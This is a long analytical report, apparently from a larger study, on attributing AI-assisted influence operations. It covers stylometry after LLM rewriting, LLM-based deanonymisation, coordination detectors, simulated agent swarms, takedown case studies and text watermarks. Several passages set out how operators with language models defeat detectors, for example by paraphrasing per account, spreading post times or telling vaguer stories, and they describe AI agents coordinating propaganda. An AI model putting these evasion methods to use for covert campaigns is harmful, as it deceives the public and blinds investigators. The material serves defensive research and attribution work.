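Malik and Awan measured how much of an author's style survives rewriting. They used blog posts, emails from the energy company Enron and Reuters news reports, all written before modern generative AI. The messages averaged 190 words. One program learned each author's habits by counting character sequences and words, and another, LUAR, built a profile of each author. A small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, then rewrote the test messages to make them clearer and more professional.

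| Texts | Possible authors | Accuracy by chance | Counting program, before and after | LUAR, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 50 | 2% | 81% → 42.5% | 81.5% → 15% |
| Enron emails | 20 | 5% | 94% → 65% | 71% → 19% |
| Reuters news | 25 | 4% | 91% → 81% | 71% → 70% |

The journalists stayed easy to identify because each covered a regular subject, which rewriting did not change. LUAR lost most of its accuracy on the blogs and emails. Rewriting by two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash, caused similar losses. Telling the assistant to preserve the author's voice did not prevent most of the loss. Correcting only grammar and spelling reduced accuracy much less, with the counting program losing 5 percentage points on the blogs.

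Pooling messages helped only up to a point. In a test with 20 bloggers, LUAR identified every author once it had eight original messages from each. With rewritten messages, its accuracy levelled off near 50%. Malik and Awan conclude that pooling does not recover the lost identity, but 50% is ten times the rate expected by chance. That would give an investigator with 20 suspects a useful lead, though not enough to accuse anyone. The programs had learned only from original writing. An investigator might do better by training a program on some of the suspects' earlier rewritten posts, if those were available.

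Rewriting a text changes its content much less than its style. *ECHO* (2026) tried to link anonymous peer reviews to submitted papers and measured the information from content and style separately, in bits. One bit halves a list of equally likely candidates. When a model paraphrased the reviews into neutral academic English, the information from content fell only from 1.12 to 1.09 bits, while the information from style fell from 0.43 to 0.17. The correct match was among the top ten candidates 63.4% of the time before any rewriting and 49.7% after heavy rewriting, compared with 5.3% by chance.

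Rewriting text to hide its author can weaken attribution more than rewriting it to improve the prose. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) notes that ordinary paraphrasing may preserve an author's style. In Zhang and Zhang's test with one target journalist, a plain paraphrase lowered the score only from 0.827 to 0.762, while rewriting aimed at the identifying traits lowered it to 0.561, close to guessing. The effect also varies with the type of text. In *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025), rewriting hindered author verification much more for speeches than for essays or Quora answers.

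There is less evidence about translation. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Mikros and Boumparis showed that a stylistic signal can survive machine translation. This could help investigators identify operators who draft in Russian and publish in German, but it does not establish how often they would succeed. The paper's experiment is a reason not to leave judgements about authorship to a chatbot. Several of the six leading models it tested confused how formally a text was written with who had written it, and three did no better than chance.

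These experiments all start with text that a person wrote. An operator may instead give a model a short instruction and publish the result, which leaves little personal style to find. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much investigators could learn about the author of a fully generated post. Such a post may still carry traces of the model, which Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found even after paraphrasing in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. But many unrelated people use the same model, so identifying it would not by itself identify the operator.

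Rewriting can also create false links. Malik and Awan found that rewriting made texts by different people more alike, so an analyst who groups accounts by style could mistake two operators who use the same AI assistant for one.

### Inferring a native language

Russian has no articles, so Russian speakers often leave out "the" and "a" when they write English. Speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean do the same, so an analyst needs several kinds of mistake before favouring one language. Researchers have trained programs to infer a writer's native language since 2005, mostly on essays by language students, who make plenty of errors.

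Utami and Sasano (2026) tried a harder test in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*. They collected 1,200 research abstracts on language technology by authors in eight groups: American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. These writers make few errors, so a program has to identify their group from subtler preferences, such as how often they use subordinate clauses. With eight options, random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

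The better of their two programs identified 73% of abstracts published up to 2015, 65% of those from 2016 to 2022, and 63% of those from 2023 to 2025. Most of the decline came before language models were widely used, while machine translation was improving quickly. The later drop was not statistically significant.

Utami and Sasano then had language models rewrite the abstracts, with instructions ranging from light proofreading to fully improving fluency. Rewriting by GPT-4o cut the program's F1 score on the oldest abstracts from 0.726 to 0.462. Only about a third of the rewritten abstracts that the program labelled American were by Americans, so an investigator who trusted that label would usually blame the wrong country. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, 46% of the program's "Korean" labels were correct before rewriting and 27% afterwards.

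The results for Chinese were different. After rewriting, the program recognised only 53% of the oldest Chinese abstracts, down from 92%, but 92% of its "Chinese" labels were correct, up from 84%. Rewriting had apparently hidden the weaker cases and left the most distinctive ones.

These figures do not transfer directly to influence operations. Utami and Sasano inferred each author's native language from names and workplaces, and had about 50 abstracts per language in each period. They tested no Slavic language, so they reported no accuracy figure for Russian.

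### Linking accounts by what they say

Since rewriting leaves most of the content intact, investigators can look for facts that connect one account to another. Language models have made this much cheaper. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that works in four steps:

1. A language model reads an account's posts and extracts details such as jobs, places and interests.
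2. A search program uses embeddings to find the most similar profiles in another set of accounts.
3. A language model compares the best candidates and either picks one or declines to answer.
4. The system scores its confidence in each match, so that researchers can discard the weak ones.

Researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They then used a system based on language models to try to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 active forum users. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were correct, the system found 45.1% of the matches. An older method that did not use language models found 0.1%.

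A larger pool of candidates made the task harder, but not by much. When 90% of its answers had to be correct, the system found 68.3% of matches among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. How much people disclosed mattered more. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films, the system matched 3.1% of those whose two sets of posts had only one film in common, and 48.1% of those whose posts had ten or more in common.

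In a separate test, an AI agent with web access correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users and got 25 wrong, at $1 to $4 per profile.

Lermen and colleagues warn that their Hacker News users were probably easier to identify than most people. All had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, so they may not have cared much about anonymity. In the LinkedIn test, every profile also had a true match in the pool.

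Influence operators are harder to identify this way, because they may invent a persona's job, home town and opinions. A search based on those details could lead to nobody, or to an innocent person who really has that job. The method looks more promising for linking fake accounts to one another, for example when an operator reuses a backstory, or for noticing real details that an operator includes by mistake.

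### The International Burke Institute

One recent operation combined polished and unpolished language. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute (IBI), a self-described "expert community" that gives an address in Israel. OpenAI banned the accounts and published its findings in August 2026.

The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and connected through VPNs. They mostly asked for English comments, which appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. They also told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. One operator also generated German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland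 and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of the channels' activity.

IBI's website published a "sovereignty index" that praised Russia and disparaged Western countries. The site listed famous experts, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to these experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The site had attributed one of the copies, about migration, to an Australian professor of food science. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, wrote in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the list included at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of IBI.

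OpenAI shared information with Meta, which removed 24 related accounts and pages from Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) adds that the operators used AI to make videos of fictitious analysts and placed fabricated papers on real academic hosting sites. The operation reached few people on most platforms, although its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put it at the lower end of the third step on the Breakout Scale.

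IBI rejected the allegations in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post. It said it operates in Israel, publishes original research and credits the sources of the works in its library.

Brandt wrote that the operators had promoted IBI without the language mistakes that used to expose such campaigns. This may be true of the posts that ChatGPT wrote, but other text in the operation was much rougher. The Telegram bio of "American Observer", a channel for which one operator had generated a profile picture, contained the phrase "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". An article on IBI's website called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. Germans call that government of Social Democrats, liberals and Greens the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours.

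OpenAI said its models had not generated the articles on the website. The phrase therefore comes from a part of the operation that the operators had apparently not put through ChatGPT, and it does not show that ChatGPT failed to disguise a Russian speaker's writing.

The phrase is strong evidence about the language of the original text. An English or German speaker would be very unlikely to think of it, but a machine translator could easily leave the word untranslated. OpenAI says only that the source was probably Slavic, because several Slavic languages have the word. The spelling fits Russian better than some other Slavic languages, since the Ukrainian word is "svitlofor" and the Bulgarian one is "svetofar".

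The phrase is much weaker evidence about who published the article. The website copied most of the articles that OpenAI sampled, so its staff may have taken this one from a Russian-language source and translated it. Many people outside Russia speak Russian, including a large community in Israel, where IBI says it is based. A genuine Israeli institute with Russian-speaking staff and a poor translation tool could have made the same mistake.

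Like the language errors in Secondary Infektion, the phrase does not help distinguish between Russian sponsors. Suppose, hypothetically, that it appears in one in 200 articles on German politics translated from Russian, and in one in 200,000 of those written in English or German. The likelihood ratio in favour of a Russian original is then 1,000. But an intelligence service and a marketing company in Moscow would both produce the phrase in one in 200 articles, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and ten more phrases of the same kind would not change it.

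OpenAI judged that the ChatGPT accounts very likely originated in Russia, but it had the Russian prompts as well as the public text. It named no agency, company or client behind them. It also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented IBI at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators. Meta reported links to "actors in Russia" and named no sponsor either.

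### Polished text and everything else

Putting text through a language model mostly removes the linguistic clues to its author. A fluent post reveals little about its author's native language, and usually too little personal style to identify anyone. But operators also produce website articles, account bios and other material that they may not bother to polish, so an operation's text as a whole can still contain these clues.

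That gap could close if operators put every article and bio through a model. Meta found some use of generative AI in every influence network it described in its August 2026 report. Mistakes like "the Svetofor coalition" will probably become rarer in new material. Operators have less control over what they published before they started using a model, because investigators may have saved copies of old posts and websites.

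## What behaviour and infrastructure can still reveal

Fake accounts have to act together to look like a popular movement, and their operators need domains and servers. Investigators can look for traces of this coordination and infrastructure, however well a model disguises the accounts' writing.

### How investigators find coordinated accounts

Most researchers use some version of the method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020). With a manual check at the end, it works like this:

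1. The analyst guesses how the accounts might be cooperating and chooses a trace that would show it, such as shared links, near-identical text or matching posting times.
2. The analyst scores how much of that behaviour each pair of accounts has in common. If one account shared 10 links, another shared 8, and 6 were the same, the pair shared 12 different links in all. Their overlap, known as the Jaccard coefficient, is 6/12, or 0.5.
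3. A program turns the scores into a network, in which each account is a point and a line joins any two accounts that behave alike.
4. The analyst removes the links that chance or a common interest could explain.
5. People inspect the remaining clusters for other signs of a common source, such as repeated usernames, shared profile pictures or links to the same suspicious domain.

Deciding which connections between accounts are too strong to be chance takes the most judgement. Suppose two accounts each post in 20 of the 720 two-minute intervals in a day. If they choose their times at random, they should coincide in about 0.6 intervals (20 × 20 / 720), so a pair that coincides in 12 would stand out. But unconnected people can coincide more often than this because they don't post at random. Supporters of the same football club, for example, sleep at similar hours and post in the same minute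 after a goal. Analysts therefore allow for how active each account is, and may give a rarely shared web link more weight than one that everybody shared.

The right time limit for matching posts depends on the suspected tactic. *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (2020) looked for similar tweets posted within seconds of each other. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) compared the meaning of posts within a one-day window, which can catch a slower campaign but also produces more coincidental matches.

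Even a strong resemblance between campaigns may have an explanation other than coordination. *Investigating State-Backed Information Operations* (Lee, 2025) reports that researchers at the University of Southern California re-examined a 2023 claim that different states were working together on influence campaigns and concluded that the campaigns were independent.

Language models mainly make it harder to choose a trace and score similarity. If every account posts its own paraphrase at its own time, identical text and matching timestamps disappear, and the scores fall towards those of unrelated users. The analyst then has to choose between a strict threshold that misses the campaign and a loose one that also flags enthusiasts. Building the network is only arithmetic, so it works as before. Manual inspection gets harder when a model can write a different biography for each account, although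 the accounts may still promote the same website.

Investigators can look for matching images instead, but programs also miss many of these matches. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), a study of coordinated campaigns, used a matching threshold that identified only 64% of the exact duplicates in a set of labelled image pairs.

### Why most flagged accounts may be real

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 are fake. A detector catches 90% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. It flags 4,500 fake accounts and 9,950 real ones, so only 31% of the flagged accounts are fake.

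A flag has a likelihood ratio of 90 (90% divided by 1%), so it raises the odds that an account is fake from 1:199 to 90:199. A platform that suspended every flagged account would therefore remove more than two real users for each fake one.

Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching the remaining fakes. If the detector caught every fake account but still flagged 1% of real ones, 33% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 90% of fakes but flagged only 0.1% of real accounts, 82% would be correct. For this reason, *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) used a strict filter that removed weak links first and then poorly connected accounts. Such a filter will probably miss more of the operators who vary their posts, though. If paraphrasing halved the original detector's catch rate to 45%, only 18% of its flags would be correct.

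Even a perfect detector would only sort the 5,000 fake accounts into clusters, without naming an owner for any of them.

### Testing detectors on planted campaigns

Researchers rarely know which accounts on a real platform are fake, so they can't count the ones a detector missed. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, got round this by adding fake channels to real data. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025, a period that included the war between Israel and Iran. They then inserted invented campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels into their copy of the data, without publishing anything on Telegram. Each day, a fake channel had ten ordinary posts as cover, plus either one or four that pushed a fictional story. An open-weight model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote the text.

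Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random fake channel above a random genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the detector looks for | Campaign it catches | Score | What the operator changes | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Each channel paraphrases | 0.36–0.53 |
| The same link within an hour | Posts with a shared link | 1.00 | Leaves out the link | Uninformative |
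| Matching times | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spreads posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Paraphrases with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Tells a vaguer story without names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four story posts a day | 1.00 | Tells a vaguer story once a day | 0.87–0.94 |

The first three changes took an operator with a language model almost no effort. Similar meaning was harder to hide. The detector for it compares embeddings and could match a Russian post with an English one, so running a campaign in two languages didn't help, and the operator had to say less to get past it.

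The detector is less effective against quiet campaigns than its scores of 0.87 to 0.94 suggest. When the fake channels paraphrased a story once a day, on average only one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious was fake. When each fake channel told the story in its own voice, the average was 0.3. The rest were genuine channels that closely resembled each other, often because they relayed the same sources.

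To catch eight of the ten fake channels in the second case, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had to set the detector's threshold so low that it also flagged 16.6% of the genuine channels, or about 32 of them. Four out of five flagged channels would have been genuine. The errors were also politically uneven. The detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. An investigator who trusted it could mistake a community that follows the same news for a covert operation.

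The detectors may perform better or worse in practice than they did in this test. The fake channels had only two weeks of history, while real operators often use older accounts, and nobody was adapting the campaigns to avoid detection.

### Swarms in simulations and on real platforms

Some researchers expect AI agents, programs in which a model chooses its own actions, to run whole campaigns. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a common goal in varied words, adapt to responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Detectors look for accounts that are suspiciously alike, so the paper predicts that agents that vary their behaviour will be harder to find, but it does not show this experimentally.

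The best-known experiment points the other way, at least for agents that aren't trying to hide. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) put 50 agents on a simulated social network resembling X. Ten were operators told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. The researchers ran the 50-round simulation three times in each of three conditions. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they also discussed strategy every five rounds.

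| Measure | Goal only | Knew teammates | Discussed strategy | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Orlando and colleagues did not run a detector on these agents, but the operators scored far above the ordinary users on post similarity and re-share overlap, which are what coordination detectors measure. Better organisation made the operators slightly more conspicuous. They also all used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, and were not told to avoid looking alike. A careful person running such a campaign could mix models and add that instruction.

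*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), the university's announcement, emphasises that the agents needed no human direction. This is true of their individual actions, but the researchers chose the candidate and the hashtag, and told some of the agents who their teammates were. Orlando and colleagues write that the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordination, but according to their appendix, the prompt that named the teammates included explicit instructions to coordinate. The near-equal results for agents that knew their teammates and agents that held discussions may therefore be partly due to that prompt.

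Other simulations measured persuasion. *IO Factory* (2026) compared a simulated population exposed to an AI-run campaign with a matched, unexposed population. Olejnik, who worked on the project, reports that the campaign moved all three measured variables in the intended direction. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), adding 80 opposing agents raised the share of simulated users against capitalism by 33.2% and the share against abortion by 12.5%. Individual messages looked ordinary, and the campaign was visible only in the overall shift. Neither result shows how real people would respond or whether an investigator could find the agents.

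Simulations can also mislead researchers about detection. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis moved their campaigns from real Telegram data into a simulated version of it, every detector failed. Even the one that compares meaning scored only 0.57 to 0.61. The detectors failed mainly because one model wrote all the simulated genuine channels, which resembled each other about 40 times more than the real channels did. The result is therefore weak evidence about detection on Telegram today. It could become more relevant if ordinary users let models write more of their posts, because real discussion would then be more uniform and campaigns would be harder to distinguish from it.

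Outside the laboratory, *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined 27,270 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It found that 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one sign of coordination, and 20 showed three or more. The signs were old-fashioned, including duplicate posts, matching activity times and names that differed only by a number. Moltbook is not an influence operation, and agents set up by strangers using the same software might well produce identical posts. Still, these agents varied their behaviour less than the forecasts suggest they could.

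A known operation may also fall somewhere between a swarm and a human team with good software. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) recommends measuring the degree to which an operation shows each feature of a swarm. It suggests looking for human editing of the messages and for changes in how the accounts divide their work after a platform removes some of them.

### Seventy websites and one deployment

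Servers and domain names can be the best evidence in a real case, but simulated campaigns have neither. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that used the company's Claude models to write for about 70 websites posing as independent newsrooms. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on or amplified the posts.

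The operators had Claude rewrite real news for different audiences, and sometimes gave the same story opposite political slants. An analyst who grouped the sites by opinion would probably have put them in separate clusters. Their publishing habits and infrastructure gave them away:

- On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, changing the tone to suit each region.
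- The operators had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and created most of the commenting accounts in June and July.
- All the sites ran behind a single deployment, meaning one hosted installation of the software, whose identifier tied them to one account.

The registration dates are the weakest of these clues, because unrelated people register domains every day. The three-minute gap is stronger, though real newspapers also publish the same news agency's report within minutes of each other. The shared deployment is the best evidence. Millions of unrelated websites use the same large hosting companies, but independent newsrooms on different continents have little reason to run their sites from one installation under one account.

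Automation helped the operators vary their articles, but it also led them to publish everything from one place at nearly the same time. They could easily have added random delays, but separating the infrastructure would have taken more work. Hosting 70 sites independently requires 70 sets of accounts and payment details, and the operators could make a mistake in any of them.

Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, but could not confirm who the agency's clients were. Anthropic does not explain what connected the agency to the account. The deployment shows that the sites are linked to each other, but attributing them to LKM requires other evidence.

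### Domains, code and suppliers

A later investigation of Falsos Amigos, the network that republished CGTN's material, shows that a small technical mistake can reveal an operator's name. Graphika's 2025 report *Falsos Amigos* could not identify the operators. The domains' registration and hosting pointed to China, and the sites' posting schedule matched CGTN's to the minute, but anyone who automatically copied CGTN's output could have produced the same schedule.

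In June 2026 VIGINUM, the French agency that counters foreign digital interference, found a login trace on one of the sites, Actu Méridien. The trace identified the site's administrator as a senior project manager at CGTN Digital, according to Domino Theory's *France Identifies Network of Fake News Sites Managed by Chinese State Media*. His GitHub page contained code for connecting websites to language models. VIGINUM also found a hidden page on the site modelled on CGTN's own website. The code alone would be modest evidence, because many programmers build such tools and anyone can copy public code. Together with the login trace, it makes a good case that a CGTN manager ran the site.

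Sometimes infrastructure leads investigators to more names than they can easily sort out. Graphika's *Glass Onion* began with websites imitating American newspapers and used the sites' technical details to trace them to a large network of Chinese companies. The Miami Herald, apparently reporting on the same investigation, counted 30 companies and three individuals in public relations and digital marketing. It was unclear whether their clients knew the sites were fake.

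Operators can hide their use of AI more easily than their websites. The operators of the CopyCop network run their own uncensored models based on Meta's open-weight Llama 3, according to *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) by the security company Recorded Future. No AI company therefore has a record of what they generate. But their sites have to be publicly reachable, and Recorded Future says several other organisations have broadly corroborated its early findings about the network's infrastructure. Operators don't necessarily start again after being exposed. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes a Russian network of imitation news sites that operated continuously from 2022 to 2026, which gives investigators years of records to compare.

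Operators also need accounts that social media platforms won't immediately remove. Anthropic linked a Turkish technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, to a software platform that managed about a thousand fake X accounts for a campaign in Malaysia. The software made each account behave like an ordinary user for a while before using it for propaganda, and regularly changed its IP address. If every account goes through the same routine, investigators can use that routine to identify accounts in the network. A shared supplier is weaker evidence of a connection, because a business that sells phone numbers or old accounts may serve many unrelated customers.

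Hosting companies, domain registrars and account sellers usually want payment, so their billing records may identify a customer. In one case Anthropic investigated, the person directing a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts also funded it. Outside researchers rarely have access to such records. The records can also point to the wrong person. Anthropic describes hackers who used stolen access keys for its models, which made their activity appear to come from the keys' owners.

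### When skill no longer points to a state

The difficulty of the Stuxnet attack helped narrow the list of suspects, but Anthropic now warns that in hacking, "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". One of its examples is a lone French-speaking activist who used AI to attack European political parties and related organisations in 2026. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen records. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would previously have required a team.

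For influence operations, scale and organisation used to be more informative than skill, and AI undermines several inferences from them:

- A large output no longer implies a large staff. Anthropic found one person in rural Bangladesh who had generated at least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 false stories with a custom program.
- Posts at all hours don't imply shifts of workers. The same person had a script that could schedule YouTube videos a month ahead.
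- Fluent text in 20 languages doesn't imply 20 translators, or even one.
- Consistent messages don't imply meetings or a chain of command. Some operations stored their doctrine and banned words in files that their AI tools reused, so the people producing content did not need to know one another.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 60% of state-run operations once published in many languages, compared with 5% of all others. Publishing in many languages then had a likelihood ratio of 12 in favour of state involvement. If AI allows 40% of the others to do the same, the ratio falls to 1.5. An investigator who starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a state is involved would have reached a probability of 75% before the change, but would reach only 27% after it.

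Other signs of resources remain more useful for attribution because a model can't supply them. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write scripts and staff contracts, according to Anthropic, but also had daily airtime on an FM radio station. Advance knowledge of a military strike, the strongest clue in the PRISONBREAK case, also depends on access to secrets rather than skill with software.

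Some investigators still treat technical complexity as a sign of resources. According to Domino Theory, a VIGINUM analyst told Le Monde that Actu Méridien's use of several servers pointed to "an actor with resources". That may be right, but one person with an AI coding assistant could probably build the same set-up. Crude work is not a reliable sign of few resources either. The network's sites were crude and attracted few readers, yet the login trace led to a manager at a state broadcaster.

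## What watermarks, provenance records and model fingerprints can show

Some AI companies now mark their models' output, and models' writing also has patterns that software can learn to recognise. Either a mark or a pattern can link a post to an AI system. An investigator still has to answer four separate questions: whether AI produced the content, which model produced it, which account requested it, and who the user was working for.

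| Technique | Made by AI? | Which model? | Which account? | On whose behalf? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | Shows likely AI involvement, if the mark survives | Usually the company only | No | No |
| Watermark with a user identifier | Same | Same | In principle | No |
| Signed provenance record | Yes, if still attached | If the company includes it | Not normally | No |
| Model fingerprint | Only with a separate test | A guess among known candidates | No | No |

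Better engineering would not change the last column, because neither the text nor the file contains any information about who is paying the user.

### How a green-list watermark works

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues showed how to leave a pattern in these picks:

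1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list gets a fixed share of the tokens, called γ (gamma).
2. It adds a bonus, δ (delta), to the model's score for every green token, which makes those tokens more probable.
3. It picks a token as usual, then draws up new lists for the next one.

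*Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) also describes a simpler version that bans red tokens. This can spoil the text when the only word that makes sense is red. Giving green tokens a bonus instead avoids most of the damage. Suppose the bonus doubles the weight of every green token. If green and red tokens start with half the probability each, the green share rises to two-thirds. But if a red word starts with a 99% probability, it still has a 98% chance of being chosen.

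Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens in a text. The test is:

**z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))**

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is how many of them are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens, so the numerator is the surplus over that number. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count typically varies by chance. The formula works because the count in unmarked text follows a binomial distribution, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains. With γ = 0.5, the count behaves like the number of heads in T fair coin tosses.

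### One short post and ten short posts

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked post of 30 tokens should contain about 15 green ones. A post with 20 has a z of 1.8, and about one unmarked post in 20 would score at least that high by chance. An investigator who tested 10,000 posts written by people would find roughly 500 with scores in that range. A text with 200 green tokens out of 300 has the same proportion of green, but its z is 5.8. Only about one unmarked text in 250 million would score that high by chance.

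Social media posts are mostly short, so an investigator may want to pool them. This works only if the posts share a source:

| Text tested | Green tokens | z | Chance of scoring this high without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post | 20 of 30 | 1.8 | 1 in 20 |
| Ten posts, all from the marked model | 200 of 300 | 5.8 | 1 in 250 million |
| Ten posts, three from the marked model | 165 of 300 | 1.7 | 1 in 21 |

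In the last row, seven unrelated posts obscure the watermark signal in the three marked ones, which would have reached a z of 3.2 if the investigator had pooled them alone.

Testing each post and pooling those with the most green tokens can produce a false positive. Among 1,000 posts written by people, about 49 will have 20 or more green tokens by chance. Any ten of those would together reach a z of at least 5.8, although no watermark is present. The investigator has to choose the pool before running the test, using other evidence that the accounts belong together, such as shared infrastructure. If ten accounts post the same sentence, the ten posts contain no more evidence than one, because the sentence's tokens fall on the same lists each time.

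### SynthID and the watermark in Claude

Google DeepMind published a different method, SynthID-Text, in 2024. Anthropic now uses a version of it, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

SynthID-Text watermarks text by choosing each token through a small tournament. If there are three secret keys, the software draws eight candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, possibly with repeats. In each round, one key and the preceding tokens determine whether a candidate scores 0 or 1. The software compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher score and breaks ties at random. The final winner goes into the text. A detector with the keys recalculates the scores of all the tokens in a text and averages them. The average should be close to 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

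The first round shows why some texts carry a stronger mark. If the two tokens in a pair differ, at least one of them scores 1 three-quarters of the time. If they are the same, the winner scores 1 only half the time. So if c is the probability that two draws are the same, the winner's expected score is 0.5 + (1 − c)/4. When the next token is equally likely to be "overcast" or "grey", c is 0.5 and the expected score is 0.625. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", almost every draw will be "Mathematica", so the expected score is about 0.5.

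Factual text and code therefore carry less of a watermark than opinion or fiction. A model that corrects only the grammar of someone's draft makes few choices, and Anthropic says the watermark may be too faint to detect. A translation by Claude carries the watermark, since Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own releases could mark them as AI text.

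A detected watermark is therefore poor evidence of deception. A Russian operator who uses Claude to translate propaganda into German will produce watermarked text, and so will an exiled Russian journalist who uses it to translate an honest article. Anthropic says that detecting the watermark does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

Investigators also depend on the company to run the test, because only the company has the key. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tested from the outside whether Claude models had a watermark at all. It had a model write a 40-digit number and then pick one of four fruits. A SynthID watermark makes some tokens more likely depending on the tokens before them, so with such a watermark, changing the last digit should shift the choice of fruit in the same direction across different sentences.

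On Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was watermarked, the share of the favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the digit, compared with 7 and 12 points on two Claude models that were not watermarked at the time. The result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had fixed in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused more often for some digits than others. An open-weight model with no watermark also showed a shift of 59 points.

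The best evidence came two months later, after Anthropic had added its watermark to the two previously unmarked models. Sonnet 5's shift rose from 12 to 47 points, and its pattern closely matched Fable's, but Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no shift. Overall, a watermark is the most likely explanation, but reaching that conclusion took thousands of requests, and the method provides no information about any particular post.

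### Putting a user identifier in the watermark

A company could in principle use a watermark to record which account requested a text, and *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) studies such schemes. The simplest would give each account its own key and test a suspicious text against every key.

False matches are much more likely when a company tests a text against a separate key for each account than when it tests a single key. Suppose the company has a million accounts and tests a 30-token post with the green-list method. If it counts 20 green tokens as a match, about 49,000 innocent accounts will match. With 300 tokens and a threshold of 200, it should expect only 0.004 false matches, so a match would probably be right. With a billion accounts, the same test would produce about four false matches. The company would then need even longer texts, but most propaganda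 posts are short.

Claude's watermark contains no such identifier. Anthropic says that neither the mark nor the key could reveal anything about a user, an organisation or a conversation. Companies have good reasons to leave identifiers out, since they would make dissidents and anonymous sources traceable along with propagandists. An identifier would also identify only an account, which may be shared, stolen or used by a contractor.

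### What the impossibility results assume

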